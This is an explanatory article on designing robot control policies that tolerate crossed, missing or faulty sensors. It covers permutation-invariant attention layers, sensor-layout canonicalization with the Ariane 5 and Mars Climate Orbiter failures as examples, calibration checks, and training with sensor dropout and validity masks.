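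The result depends on the keys being right. Suppose the cables change places during the run and for a moment each copy outputs the key of its old channel. The cosine then gets the weight of 0.75 and the sine gets zero:

0.75 × 0.98 + 0 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.86.

The force is 34.4 N, the same wrong force that the fixed-weight policy produced. The fixed-weight policy would repeat this mistake for as long as the cables were crossed, while the shared network can correct its keys after a few more readings. Ignoring the order of inputs does not protect against an incorrect reading, because its value enters the sum in whatever order it arrives.

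In this example, the force also depends on the number of channels. If each of the three readings arrives twice, the sum doubles to 0.55 and the force to 22 N. Getting back to 11 N requires halving the layer's output. Softmax would make this correction unnecessary, because duplicating every channel halves every weight.

### Identifying a channel from its history

A single reading rarely shows what a channel measures. In the five-channel example, the cart's position and the sine of the pole's angle were both 0.2. A shared network without memory would have to give both channels the same key, and therefore the same weight, although the sine should count thirty times as much as the position.

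The policy can tell the cart's position from the sine of the pole's angle by how the next few readings change. If it keeps pushing right with 11 N, the cart moves right and its position rises, while the pole swings back towards upright and its sine falls. Tang and Ha found that this memory can come from either a recurrent network, which updates an internal state at every step, or an ordinary network that receives several recent readings at once. They used the second for images because it is more practical with so many inputs.

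Even a long history of readings may not be enough to identify which sensor feeds each channel. In Tang and Ha's example of a legged robot, most readings are joint angles and velocities, which have the same limits and rise and fall in similar patterns as the robot walks. The previous action helps because each joint responds to its own motor. If the policy sends a strong command to one knee and a channel changes straight afterwards, that channel probably measures that knee.

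A one-kilogram cart with a light pole is a simple example. An 11 N push raises the cart's velocity by about 0.22 m/s in the next 0.02 seconds and lowers the pole's angular velocity, so the two channels change in opposite directions.

A later design for walking robots also uses actions to identify inputs. *Generalized Locomotion in Out-of-distribution Conditions with Robust Transformer* (2025) groups the readings by leg and processes each leg's last 10 steps with shared weights, so that a robot that has learned to walk with a broken joint in one leg might apply the same skill to another. The network still needs a way to distinguish the legs, so it receives an extra input computed from the previous action.

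### Shuffled channels in four simulated tasks

Tang and Ha tested the layer on the pole-balancing task, a four-legged robot and two video games. All four run in simulation, so the experiments used no real sensors.

In the first task, the policy has to swing the pole up from a highly randomised start and then keep it upright near the centre of the track. Tang and Ha trained the policy with an evolution strategy, which tries many random variations of the weights and moves towards those that score best. The table gives the average scores over 1,000 test episodes.

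| Test | Ordinary network | AttentionNeuron |
|---|---|---|
| Five readings in the usual order | 593 | 472 |
| Five readings, shuffled | 38 | 471 |
| Each reading twice | 593 (trained on ten inputs) | 471 |
| Five readings and five channels of noise | 137 (trained on ten inputs) | 461 |

The scores of 472 and 471 match the proof's prediction. Scores for individual episodes have a standard deviation of about 426, so an average over 1,000 episodes is uncertain by about 13 points. The gap between 472 and 461 is within that uncertainty, but the gap between 472 and 593 is far outside it. Tang and Ha attribute the lower score to the time the layer needs at the start of each episode to identify what the channels measure. On a machine whose cables never change, this delay would lower the score without any benefit.

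The tests with ten inputs are less impressive than they appear in the table. As in the three-channel example, the extra inputs change the size of the sums, and Tang and Ha compensated by multiplying the layer's output by 0.5. They could do this because they knew how many channels they had added. A robot that gained five channels in the field would need a way to make this correction itself.

The noise was also fairly weak. Its standard deviation was 0.1, while the cosine is close to 1 when the pole is nearly upright, so a noise channel could add little to the sum even at full weight. The test suggests that the policy can tolerate a few weak, irrelevant channels, but it provides little evidence about strong ones.

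The four-legged robot, known as the PyBullet Ant, has eight joints and 28 readings. An ordinary network scored 2,700 with the readings in order and 232 with them shuffled. A policy with the AttentionNeuron layer, which ignores the order of its inputs, scored 2,576 with shuffled readings, only about 5% below the ordinary network's score with ordered readings.

Tang and Ha also used the Ant to test whether an engineer could convert an existing policy instead of training a new one. They recorded 1,000 runs of the ordinary network and trained an invariant one to copy its actions by behaviour cloning. A copy with the same network design as before averaged 2,034, with widely varying results, and a larger copy reached 2,579. Conversion would be useful in practice because many companies already have a working policy and would not want to repeat its training.

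The policy for the video game Pong received the screen as 196 square patches, each treated as a channel. The layer turned the shuffled patches into a 20 by 20 grid of summaries and passed it to a standard image-processing network. The policy, again trained to copy an existing one, won every game 21–0 with a shuffled screen.

In another Pong test, Tang and Ha removed a random share of the patches during training and a fixed set during each test game. Scores fell as they removed more patches. A policy trained with 80% of the patches missing rarely won under the same conditions, but did reasonably well when it received the whole screen. On their website, a policy plays with only 30% of the patches. These results are good evidence that the layer can use whatever channels are available. They are weaker evidence about damaged cameras, because the software deleted the missing patches from the list,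 while a camera with a dirty lens would still send them as dark or blurred images.

The last task was CarRacing, where the policy steers a car from images of the track. Tang and Ha trained their policy on a plain green background and then replaced the background with four pictures. They compared their policy with AttentionAgent alone and with AttentionAgent combined with NetRand. AttentionAgent is an earlier policy that selects a few important image patches, and NetRand is a technique for coping with unfamiliar images. The column headings are the names of the pictures.

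| Policy | Training background | KOF | Mt. Fuji | Ukiyoe | DS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttentionAgent | 901 | −81 | −57 | −107 | −56 |
| AttentionAgent with NetRand | 885 | −51 | 709 | 656 | 122 |
| AttentionAgent with AttentionNeuron | 801 | 646 | 503 | 661 | 171 |

AttentionNeuron greatly improved AttentionAgent's scores, but so did NetRand, which scored higher on Mt. Fuji and about the same on Ukiyoe. The proof of invariance does not explain these results, since a new background changes what the patches contain, not their order. Tang and Ha suspect that the layer learned to discard details that do not matter for driving. That is plausible, but the architecture does not guarantee it, and the poor score on the DS background shows that it does not always work.

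### What invariance costs

Tang and Ha also reshuffled the channels repeatedly during each episode, which the policies had not trained for.

| Steps between shuffles | Cart-pole | Ant | Pong | CarRacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 107 | 2,053 | −20 | 732 |
| 50 | 163 | 2,319 | −20 | 772 |
| 100 | 242 | 2,406 | −10 | 768 |
| 200 | 318 | 2,493 | −2 | 774 |
| 500 | 407 | 2,548 | 18 | 805 |
| No reshuffling | 472 | 2,576 | 21 | 801 |

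The cart-pole policy lost more than three quarters of its score when the channels changed places every 25 steps, and the Pong policy went from a perfect record to losing most games with a shuffle every 100 steps. The Ant and car policies were much less sensitive. This is probably because each shuffle causes a short period of wrong keys, which does more damage in some tasks than in others. A pole can fall over or a ball can get past the paddle in that time, but a four-legged robot can take a few bad steps and keep walking.

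A technician who crosses two cables does it once, usually with the machine switched off. The machine then runs with the new order from the start, so the relevant figure is 471 rather than 107. Repeated shuffling would be more relevant to a loose connector or to software that sends readings in whatever order they become available.

Having to identify channels can also affect how a machine moves. In CarRacing, the car at first jittered left and right, even on straight roads. Tang and Ha suspect that this happened because the layer computed its keys from the differences between successive images. Those differences are small on a straight road, and constant steering makes them larger. They stopped the jitter by averaging the layer's output over time. On a real vehicle, such movements would wear out the steering and alarm the passengers, so engineers would have to check for them.

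For images, performance depends on the size of the patches used as input channels. Patches of 6 by 6 pixels worked well and 4 by 4 worked to some extent, but single pixels failed. Smaller patches also require more computation, because there are more of them and the layer computes a weight for every combination of query and patch. CarRacing already requires 1,024 × 256, or about 260,000, weights for each image.

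Training also took a lot of computing. The cart-pole policy went through 14,000 rounds of 4,096 episodes each, or about 57 million episodes, which took three days on 256 processors. CarRacing took ten days. Tang and Ha did not try to make training efficient, so these figures are not a lower limit.

Finally, the layer makes only the inputs interchangeable. If a technician crosses the cables to two motors, each motor will receive the command meant for the other. Tang and Ha write that a policy would need feedback from its surroundings, including rewards, to work out what each action does.

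### Simpler networks and reordered actions

Pedersen and Risi showed that attention is not essential. Their network also gives each reading to its own copy of a small recurrent network, but then takes the plain average of the copies' outputs. A second recurrent network uses this average to choose the action. The average does not depend on the order of the inputs, and its size does not depend on how many there are, so the network meets both conditions.

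The tests used three small simulated tasks. In one, the policy has to balance a pole that starts almost upright, and the maximum score is 500. The new network scored 485 when the input order changed at the start of each episode and 482 when it changed every five steps. A standard recurrent network scored 173 and 23 in the same two tests. On the other two tasks, swinging up a two-jointed arm and driving a car out of a valley, the new network's score stayed roughly the same however often the order changed. It also scored 488 on the pole task when every reading arrived twice, with no rescaling needed, because duplicating every number leaves an average unchanged.

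In Tang and Ha's task, the controller has to swing the pole up from a random start, which is much harder than keeping an upright pole from falling. We therefore can't conclude that averaging copes better with sudden changes than attention does.

A version without memory did even better on the pole-balancing task, scoring 496 when its inputs were shuffled every five steps. This seems to contradict the argument that a network needs a channel's history. Without memory, the network responds only to the set of current values, so it cannot distinguish a position of 0.1 and an angle of zero from a position of zero and an angle of 0.1. Evidently this ambiguity does little harm in a task this simple. But most training runs with memoryless input units did not find a good policy within 5,000 rounds, while the recurrent version typically needed only hundreds. Pedersen and Risi expect memory to matter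 more when the values on different channels overlap more.

They also extended the idea to actions, by giving each action its own copy of another shared network. The policy did well when the order of inputs and actions was random but fixed for the whole episode, and increasingly badly when the order changed during the episode. After each change, the policy's next action is effectively random, because it has to act to find out what its outputs do. One try is enough in the pole task, where the only actions are pushing left and pushing right. A robot with a dozen motors would need many more tries, and could fall over while making them.

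*Structurally Flexible Neural Networks* (Pedersen, Plantec and colleagues, 2024) took this further with a network that learns from rewards while in use. The paper describes a conflict it calls the symmetry dilemma. A network whose connections all have the same weight is perfectly invariant but useless, because all its units compute the same thing. The shared parts must come to do different jobs, but they may drift towards the same behaviour if they receive similar inputs.

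Their solution uses three types of unit and three types of connection, with some connections left out at random. Each connection has a small recurrent network that adjusts its strength according to the activity at both ends and the latest reward. Evolution sets only the 565 numbers that define how these units and connections behave. With the same 565 numbers, the network learned all three tasks that Pedersen and Risi had used, although the tasks range from two to six inputs and from two to three actions. A version with no connections left out made no progress.

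The network starts each task with random connections and has eight episodes to organise itself. Its scores generally improved over the eight episodes, and they were similar when Pedersen and colleagues shuffled the inputs and actions at the start. This is the most flexible design in this line of research, since it can handle crossed motor cables as well as crossed sensor cables. It is also the hardest to use safely, because a real machine could be damaged in the early episodes while the network is still learning what its actions do. The tests covered only small simulated tasks with a few discrete actions, and did not include faulty sensors.

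### Faster training

Other researchers have kept Tang and Ha's design and tried to make it cheaper to train. *Optimizing Sensory Neurons* replaces each key K with

K′ = K² + 2K + Q|1 + K|

before the layer compares it with the query Q. The new key still depends only on its own channel and on a fixed query, so the proof of invariance goes through as before. The researchers trained both versions on Tang and Ha's four tasks.

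| Task | Original layer | Modified layer |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 14,000 rounds, 6 days | 5,000 rounds, 2 days |
| Ant | 15,000 rounds, 36 days | 5,000 rounds, 9 days |
| CarRacing | 4,000 rounds, 73 days | 700 rounds, 25 days |
| Pong | 90,000 rounds, 16 days | 9,000 rounds, 2 days |

The final scores were close to those of the original. Training took longer than Tang and Ha's because the researchers used a single workstation. A 25-day training run is still a serious obstacle to adapting a policy to a new machine. The study measures training speed and does not test how the policies respond to faulty readings.

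Adeel and Bilal (2026), in *Scalable Machines with Intrinsic Higher Mental-State Dynamics*, modified the same layer so that queries, keys and values adjust one another before the network applies attention, a mechanism inspired by brain cells. They reran Tang and Ha's code as a baseline. After 10,000 training episodes by their count, the original layer scored 340 on the cart-pole whether its inputs were in order or shuffled. The modified layer scored 538 with inputs in order and 536 with inputs shuffled.

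Earlier in training, after 1,000 episodes, the new layer scored 428 with the readings in order but only 267 with them shuffled. An exactly invariant layer should score the same either way, apart from chance differences between test episodes, so anyone planning to rely on this version should first check that the proof applies to it.

Adeel and Bilal also added two channels of noise to the cart-pole's five readings and examined which channels received the most attention. After 100 training episodes, the original layer still gave the noise substantial weight, while the new layer gave it almost none. This was very early in training, so it does not contradict Tang and Ha's score of 461 with five noise channels, but it suggests that the original layer is slow to learn to ignore irrelevant inputs. These experiments were also simulations.

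### Inputs with labels or positions

A network does not have to infer what a channel measures if each reading comes with that information. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fluid Controls* applies this to sensors in a simulated fluid. Its policy uses a Point Transformer, an attention network that receives each sensor's position along with its measurement. The order of the sensors makes no difference, and one policy can work with different layouts because it takes the positions into account. The policy needs no warm-up period to identify the channels, but somebody has to measure the sensor positions and enter them correctly.

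*Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues, October 2026) reports the broadest comparison so far of policies that ignore the order of their inputs with policies that don't. The policies play 13 Atari games from a list of the objects on the screen, such as the ball and the two paddles in Pong. Each entry gives the object's type, position and velocity. Some policies process the list with a transformer and average the results, which makes the action independent of the order. The others join the entries end to end and feed them into an ordinary network.

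Shuffling the list of inputs had almost no effect on the transformer policies, but the ordinary networks lost 85 to 93% of their performance. In Pong, the ordinary networks' average score fell from 18 to −21, the worst possible, while a transformer that received the same information stayed at 18. The researchers repeated the training five times for each game, so this is strong evidence that ordinary networks' dependence on order is a general problem, not one specific to the cart-pole.

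However, invariance did not make the policies better at the normal games. With the objects' screen positions as inputs, the transformer scored 0.54 on a scale where 1 is human level, slightly below the ordinary network's 0.62. The transformer scored higher than the ordinary network only when Derstroff and colleagues gave the positions relative to an important object, usually the player. This raised the transformer's score to 1.10 and the ordinary network's to 0.77. They had expected relative positions to help because a situation then looks the same wherever it occurs on the screen.

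The transformer also works when the number of objects changes. In a simulated game of tag, Derstroff and colleagues trained it with five moving distractors and then tested it with none, one and ten. It made about 22 catches each time. The ordinary network has a fixed number of slots, so it could not accept ten distractors.

Because each entry is labeled with the type of object it describes, the policy doesn't need the history and past actions that Tang and Ha's layer depends on. A real system would have to get those labels from somewhere, and they can be wrong, as one probably was on Qantas flight 72. Derstroff and colleagues read the objects straight from the game's memory, which is equivalent to having a perfect sensor, and leave tests with imperfect detection and physical robots to future work. There is more evidence from hardware for canonicalization. *Sensor-Layout-Agnostic Navigation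 via Geometric Observation Canonicalization* (2026) describes tests of a flying robot with a camera that dropped out and a depth sensor of a different type.

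## The case for converting every sensor layout to one format

Canonicalization converts all sensor readings to the format the policy was trained on before they reach the policy. Engineers describe what each sensor measures, in which units, and where it sits on the machine, and a program uses these descriptions to convert the readings. When a technician fits a different sensor, someone updates its description, and the policy doesn't need to be retrained.

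Converting every sensor layout to one format is the most exact known remedy for a format change. If a new gyroscope reports 28.6 degrees per second, the program multiplies by π/180 and the policy receives 0.5 radians per second, starting with the first reading. An engineer can check the conversion by reading one line of code. But the conversion is one more place to make a mistake, and such mistakes have destroyed two spacecraft that ran on hand-written software.

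### Two spacecraft lost to data conversion

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its launch sequence on 4 June 1996. Two inertial reference systems measured its orientation and movement, using software almost unchanged from Ariane 4. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), this software converted a value related to horizontal velocity from a floating-point number to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times faster than Ariane 4, and the value exceeded that limit. The backup system shut down, and the active system did the same about 0.05 seconds later.

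Engineers had looked for this kind of error and found seven variables at risk. They protected only four, to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They believed that the other three had physical limits or wide safety margins. Nobody appears to have checked this belief against Ariane 5's trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the specification. The calculation aligned the sensors before launch and served no purpose in flight.

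A second format error followed. The active unit sent diagnostic data as it failed, and the main computer read this as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. A marker for diagnostic data could have prevented that command, but the rocket would still have had no guidance. The software had detected the overflow, but the rocket was lost because the specification required a shutdown after any such error. That rule makes sense if one unit's hardware fails at random, but not if both units share a design flaw. The board recommended that sensors keep sending their best estimate instead.

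NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999 because of a wrong unit. Small thruster firings changed the spacecraft's path during its nine-month journey, and navigators calculated their effect using data from a program on the ground. The specification required that data in newton-seconds, but the program wrote it in pound-force seconds, according to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999). One pound-force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigation software underestimated every firing by that factor. The spacecraft was supposed to pass 226 km above Mars at its closest approach, but it came within about 57 km, below the 80 km minimum it could survive.

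The same file also had formatting errors that made it unusable for the first four months of the flight, until engineers fixed them. Within a week of starting to use the corrected file, the navigators saw signs that it understated the effect of the firings, but they did not find the cause until after the loss. The spacecraft's own software calculated the effect of the firings in the correct units and sent the results to Earth. NASA writes that comparing those results with tracking data early on might have exposed the error.

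### Interface checks and calibration

An interface check compares incoming data with its description before anything uses the data. The table shows how three common checks apply to the pole on the cart.

| Check | What it compares | Example it catches | Example it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema | Number, names and data types of the channels | A sixth reading | Sine and cosine with each other's names |
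| Range | Each value with its physical limits | A sine of 28.6 | A sine frozen at 0.7 |
| Unit | The declared unit with the one the policy needs | A gyroscope declared in degrees per second | The same gyroscope wrongly declared in radians per second |

A range check can catch some unit errors. If the pole never turns faster than 10 radians per second, a reading of 28.6 must be wrong. But a slow turn of 0.1 radians per second is 5.7 degrees per second, and a reading of 5.7 would pass the check. A unit check that relied on the specification would not have saved the Mars Climate Orbiter, because the specification named the right unit but the program used a different one.

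An end-to-end test catches errors like these because it compares the converted data with a known physical event. An engineer can turn the pole through 90 degrees by hand and integrate the gyroscope's readings over time. The result should be 1.57 radians, and a result of 90 means the readings are in degrees. NASA found no sign that anyone had tested the orbiter's ground software end to end. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board concluded that feeding simulated flight signals to Ariane 5's inertial unit would have revealed the fault.

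Cameras need calibration, which means measuring the numbers in their description. The intrinsic parameters, such as focal length, determine which direction each pixel faces relative to the lens. The extrinsic parameters give the camera's position and orientation on the robot. *Spatially Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) describes a typical procedure for a robot arm. The researchers located the camera relative to a printed calibration board and measured by hand where the board stood relative to the robot. They then corrected the result by comparing the gripper tip's calculated position in the image with its actual position there.

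### One range image from any set of cameras

*Sensor-Layout-Agnostic Navigation via Geometric Observation Canonicalization*, by Welf Rehberg and Kostas Alexis, applies conversion to a four-rotor drone that has to reach a goal without hitting anything. The drone carries depth cameras, which measure a distance at every pixel. If pixel (u, v) of camera j measures a depth d, the program calculates the position p of that point relative to the robot:

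p = R_j K_j⁻¹ [u, v, 1]ᵀ d + t_j.

K_j contains the camera's intrinsic parameters, R_j is its orientation on the robot and t_j is its position. The program then converts p into a distance and a direction, and stores the distance in a grid of 90 columns and 45 rows that surrounds the robot. Each column covers 4 degrees of the horizon.

Suppose a camera sits 0.1 m ahead of the robot's centre and faces left, and its central pixel measures 2 m. The measured point is 0.1 m ahead of the centre and 2 m to the left, so the program puts it in the grid at a distance of about 2 m and a bearing of 87 degrees. If a second camera elsewhere on the robot sees the same point, the program puts it in the same cell. If two measurements in one cell differ, the program keeps the shorter distance, because an error may then cause an unnecessary detour but cannot hide an obstacle that another camera sees.

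The policy receives 1/distance, so nearby objects produce large numbers and open space produces zero. If cells that no camera covers were also zero, they would look like open space. The lost sine reading caused the same problem on the pole. The program therefore adds a validity mask, a second grid with a 1 in each cell that has a measurement and a 0 elsewhere.

Rehberg and Alexis trained the policy by reinforcement learning in a simulator, where each episode had a new set of one to four cameras. The cameras could face any compass direction, tilt up or down by up to 45 degrees and roll by up to 90. Their horizontal field of view ranged from 50 to 131 degrees. The reward favoured flying towards directions that the mask marked as covered, and penalised approaching a visible obstacle too fast.

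The mask helped only when combined with an extra training task. Without either, the policy succeeded in 76% of test flights and crashed in 12%. Adding the mask as an input reduced crashes to 10% but also reduced successes to 66%, because more flights ran out of time. When the network also had to reconstruct the range image and mask from its internal summary, successes rose to 88% and crashes fell to 8%. The extra task presumably forced the network to retain information about which areas were visible.

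The next table gives the results by number of cameras, with 37 obstacles in the room. In the last column, one camera failed during the flight.

| Cameras | Directions covered | Success | Crashes | Success after losing one camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 78% | 13% | – |
| 2 | 22% | 87% | 9% | 74% |
| 3 | 31% | 91% | 6% | 85% |
| 4 | 38% | 94% | 4% | 92% |
| 5 | 46% | 95% | 3% | – |
| 6 | 50% | 94% | 4% | – |
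| 7 | 55% | 94% | 3% | – |

The policy trained with at most four cameras, so the last three rows show that it can use larger layouts than those it trained on. Success stops improving at about four cameras, probably because extra cameras add little useful information for avoiding obstacles.

A drone that loses one of its three cameras in flight succeeds 85% of the time, while a drone that starts with two succeeds 87%. The gaps in the other rows are similarly small. Most of the harm therefore comes from having fewer cameras, and the sudden change adds little. However, the simulation removed the failed camera's readings and set its part of the mask to zero, so the policy's input immediately marked which directions were no longer visible. A frozen camera would keep delivering old distances with a mask of 1, and another program would have to detect the freeze before the mask could help.

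The flexibility reduces performance only slightly. On eight fixed layouts, the general policy succeeded in 93% of flights, compared with 95% for policies trained on one layout each. An older design for single-camera drones, retrained for each of six cameras, reached 88%, compared with 90% for the general policy.

The researchers also flew a real drone down a corridor full of panels and through a dense forest, with no further training. When the only active camera faced away from the goal, the drone turned on the spot before it moved forward. In one flight, they switched off one camera and switched on another facing the opposite way. The drone stopped, turned about 180 degrees and flew on. It also worked with a replacement depth sensor whose horizontal field of view was 56 degrees instead of 87. These flights are good evidence that the conversion works with real, noisy sensors, but they are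 demonstrations without success rates, so the reliability estimates still come from the simulator.

### Policies that receive the sensor positions

Some sensor readings have no natural common grid. A pressure reading at one point on a wing doesn't give the pressure a few centimetres away, so a program can't simply treat it as a reading from the position the policy expects. The alternative is to give the policy a description of the sensor layout.

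*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fluid Controls* does this with two networks. The first takes the sensor positions and outputs the weights of the second, which turns the readings into actions, so each layout in effect gets its own policy. The researchers tested the controller in two simulations. In one, it uses eight sensors and four actuators to calm a chaotic wave. In the other, it uses six sensors and three air jets to steady the lift on a wing.

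Like an ordinary policy, the two-network policy did much worse when researchers trained it on one sensor layout and then shifted the sensors. In the wave simulation, a shift of only about 2% of the simulation's length was enough to cause this. The policy kept its performance only after training with randomly shifted sensors. It therefore has to train on varied sensor positions to learn how to use the position data it receives.

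The first network ignores the order of the positions, but the second takes the readings in a fixed order, so the policy as a whole is not permutation-invariant. Swapping two sensor cables would still produce wrong actions.

Robot arms with ordinary colour cameras can use the same idea. *VersaCamVLA* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) adds it to π0.5, a vision-language-action model, which is a large pretrained policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The added encoder combines the images from any number of cameras, and each camera's position and orientation, into a summary of fixed size. In simulation, moving the cameras to unfamiliar positions cut the original model's success rate from 48.9% to 32.9%, but the modified model's only from 53.4% to 52.6%. On a real two-armed robot, with 60 trials per condition, the original model's success rate fell from 42% to 13%,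 while the modified model's went from 53% to 58%.

### When the description is wrong

Conversion passes any error in the sensor description directly into the policy's input. If the description of the drone's left-facing camera is wrong by 9 degrees, an obstacle 2 m away appears about 30 cm to one side of its true position. At 5 m the error is nearly 80 cm, more than enough to make a tree trunk appear to be in a gap that is actually clear.

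Small errors in the camera parameters seem to do little harm. Rehberg and Alexis deliberately gave the conversion program wrong parameters and found no loss of performance for errors of up to about 9 degrees in a camera's compass direction, 7 degrees in its tilt, or 4 cm in its horizontal position. Han and colleagues gave each camera random errors with standard deviations of 5 cm and 5 degrees along each axis, and the success rate fell only from 52.6% to 50.4%. Their result may not carry over to a method that relies only on conversion, because their policy also receives ordinary camera images.

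*SpatialVAM* (2026) tests a real robot arm whose policy depends entirely on converted images. The program merges the depth cameras' data into a cloud of coloured points and draws that cloud from fixed virtual viewpoints. With errors of 2 cm and 2 degrees, success fell from 57.1% to 51.4%, a difference of four successes in 70 trials that could easily be chance. When training included the same errors, success was 54.3%.

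Calibration records often contain errors. *Toward Embodiment Equivariant Vision-Language-Action Policy* (2025) states that cameras in real robot datasets are "often not well calibrated", and that the resulting position error grows with the distance between camera and gripper. *Unify Robot Actions in Camera Frame* (2025) recalculated the camera positions in the robot dataset DROID, and the new positions matched the images better than the recorded ones. An engineer could run a similar comparison at every start-up to detect a camera that has been knocked out of place.

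A wrong label is worse than a slightly wrong angle. If a technician swaps the labels of the sine and cosine channels, the conversion program creates the same swap that made the fixed-weight policy push three times too hard. Both values are unitless and lie between −1 and 1, so the data passes all three interface checks. On a drone with matching cameras on its left and right, swapped labels would make an obstacle on the left appear on the right, and the mask would still mark both sides as covered. The small errors in these calibration tests cannot be used to predict how a policy would respond to such a swap.

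### Describing a sensor or inferring what it measures

A permutation-invariant policy, such as Tang and Ha's with its AttentionNeuron layer, doesn't use channel labels, so it can recover by itself when channels are swapped. A conversion program misreads the swapped channels until a person corrects its description of the sensor layout. When the description is correct, though, the converted readings are right immediately, while the invariant policy first has to identify its channels.

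Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?*, trained three existing types of policy, none of them permutation-invariant, on six simulated robot-arm tasks with cameras in varying positions. Some policies received the camera's position and orientation, and others had to infer them from the image. Providing this information raised success rates in all 18 comparisons, by 0.4 to 35 percentage points. Policies without it needed several times as many camera positions in training to do equally well.

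The policies that weren't given a description of the camera's position had often learned to infer it from the table and floor in the background. This worked while the robot stood in one place on the table. When Jiang and colleagues moved the robot and table around, the background no longer showed where the camera was relative to the robot, and the policies succeeded less often. A policy that infers the camera's position depends on clues that can disappear without anyone noticing. A description can also go out of date, but an engineer can measure the position again and compare it with the record.

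## The case for training a policy on sensor failures

The drone that kept flying after losing a camera had practised in simulation with many different sets of cameras. Training on failures extends this idea to any sensor. The training program removes or corrupts readings but rewards the policy only for doing the task, so the policy can learn to move in a way that needs less information. Fault detection and format conversion do not provide this ability, which the machine still needs after an engineer disconnects a broken sensor.

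Robot designers now use the idea widely. *MAMMOTH* (2026), for example, is an off-road driving policy built to run on any subset of its sensors, which include a colour camera, a thermal camera and a 3D scanner.

### Modality dropout

Ordinary dropout switches off random units in a neural network during training so that the network does not rely too heavily on any one of them. Modality dropout does the same with whole sensors. In *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation*, Liu, Siravuru and colleagues (2017) developed an early version for reinforcement learning and tested it in a car-racing simulator.

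Their car had three sensors: a laser rangefinder, a front camera and a set of physical measurements such as speed. Of the eight possible on/off combinations, the program chose with equal probability among the seven that leave at least one sensor on, so each sensor was off three sevenths of the time.

The program also scaled up the remaining signals to keep their total roughly constant. If sensor i supplies Kᵢ numbers, and δᵢ is 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off, the multiplier is

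α = Σ Kᵢ / Σ δᵢKᵢ.

The camera supplied 87.9% of the numbers, so without it the others grew by a factor of 1/0.121, or about 8.3.

A policy trained with dropout could still drive when both the camera and the laser were off, while one trained without it did much worse as soon as it lost the camera. Mild sensor noise reduced the dropout policy's score by 9.8% and a baseline's by 51.7%. But the baseline had a different design, in which one network chose between three single-sensor policies, so the gap does not isolate the effect of dropout. The track also had no obstacles or other cars.

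The pole on the cart illustrates how much a policy can gain from such training. Suppose the sine is missing, so the other terms add up to 5 N when the correct force is 11 N. The cosine of 0.98 means that the sine is either 0.2 or −0.2. If the pole leaned right in 80% of similar moments during training, the average sine was

0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.12.

A policy trained to minimise squared error would then push with 5 + 30 × 0.12 = 8.6 N. This is closer to 11 N, but when the pole leans left, the correct force is −1 N and the policy pushes the wrong way. Training teaches the policy to make the best guess from the remaining readings, but it cannot add information that they lack.

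### An encoder with masks

A policy cannot distinguish a zero that replaces a missing reading from a real zero. Peri, Pandit and colleagues, in *Simple Masked Training Strategies Yield Control Policies That Are Robust to Sensor Failure*, which they presented in 2024, avoid this with a validity mask like the drone's. Their encoder, the part of the network that summarises the readings for the policy, works as follows:

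1. The readings from the robot's own body, such as joint angles, form one list. The program replaces missing readings with zero and appends a 1 or 0 for each sensor to mark it as present or absent. A small network turns the list into a vector of 512 numbers.
2. Each camera has its own image-processing network, which also produces a vector. If a camera is missing, the program leaves its vector out.
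3. The program adds a learned label to each vector to identify its source.
4. A transformer combines the available vectors with one extra vector that is always present. Its output for the extra vector is the summary.

During training, the program picks a random group of 1 to M − 1 of the M sensors and drops each sensor in that group with probability p, so at least one sensor always remains. If all group sizes are equally likely, each sensor is missing from a fraction p/2 of the training batches.

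Peri and colleagues first tried giving every body sensor its own transformer input, as they did for the cameras. This made training highly unstable. On one simulated walking task, only one run in five succeeded with 16 attention heads (parallel copies of the attention calculation), and none succeeded with eight or four. They suspect that a network cannot easily turn a few numbers into a meaningful vector of 512 numbers. They therefore kept the body sensors in fixed positions in a shared list, so the policy has no protection against two of them swapping places.

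### Masks compared with filled-in readings

The alternative to a mask is imputation, which fills in an estimate of the missing reading. The simplest estimate is zero. A learned imputation network instead predicts the reading from recent history, in this case the last 10 time steps.

Peri and colleagues compared the three methods on Walker, a simulated two-legged figure with seven sensors, by removing one sensor at a time. Ordinary policies scored 900 to 950 with every sensor working. When zeros replaced the missing readings, the score depended on which sensor was removed, and the best score was 5 to 20 times the worst. Learned imputation narrowed this range and raised the average, but the policy trained with masks did better still.

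Peri and colleagues also tested a simulation of Cassie, a two-legged robot that is harder to balance. Filling in zeros did not produce a working policy, and learned imputation scored far below the masked policy. The imputation network was accurate for the first 5 to 10 steps, then quickly got worse at about the time the robot began to lose its balance. The robot fell within about 250 steps. They suggest that errors compound, as in behaviour cloning, because wrong estimates take the robot into states that were rare in the imputation network's training data. A history of 50 steps made no clear difference, and a recurrent network only slightly delayed the large errors.

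The next experiments used simulated robot arms with four kinds of image: colour and depth from a camera on the robot, and colour and depth from a separate camera pointed at it. The table gives average success rates with one kind of image missing.

| Task | Ordinary policy, nothing missing | Reconstructing the missing image | Masked encoder without dropout | Masked encoder with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
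| Pick up a cube | 100% | 72% | 17% | 86% |
| Pick up household objects | 83% | 62% | 18% | 79% |
| Stack cubes | 96% | 72% | 15% | 82% |
| Open a drawer | 81% | 70% | 19% | 79% |
| Open a door | 76% | 65% | 28% | 77% |

The encoder without dropout has the same structure as the one with dropout and can accept any subset of images, yet it failed most of the time. Accepting missing inputs is evidently not enough for a policy to act well without them. When only one kind of image remained, the policy trained with dropout kept about 70 to 80% of its normal performance.

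The extra training time was moderate. Learning to stack cubes took 32 hours instead of 25, and training the simulated Cassie took almost exactly as long as before.

### Cassie and the power switch

When a sensor fails on a machine that has to balance, continuing to walk may be safer than switching off. When Peri and colleagues cut the power to the real Cassie in the middle of a squat, the robot immediately toppled over, and a falling robot can damage itself and anything near it. Switching off is simpler, and it was harmless for the pole on the cart.

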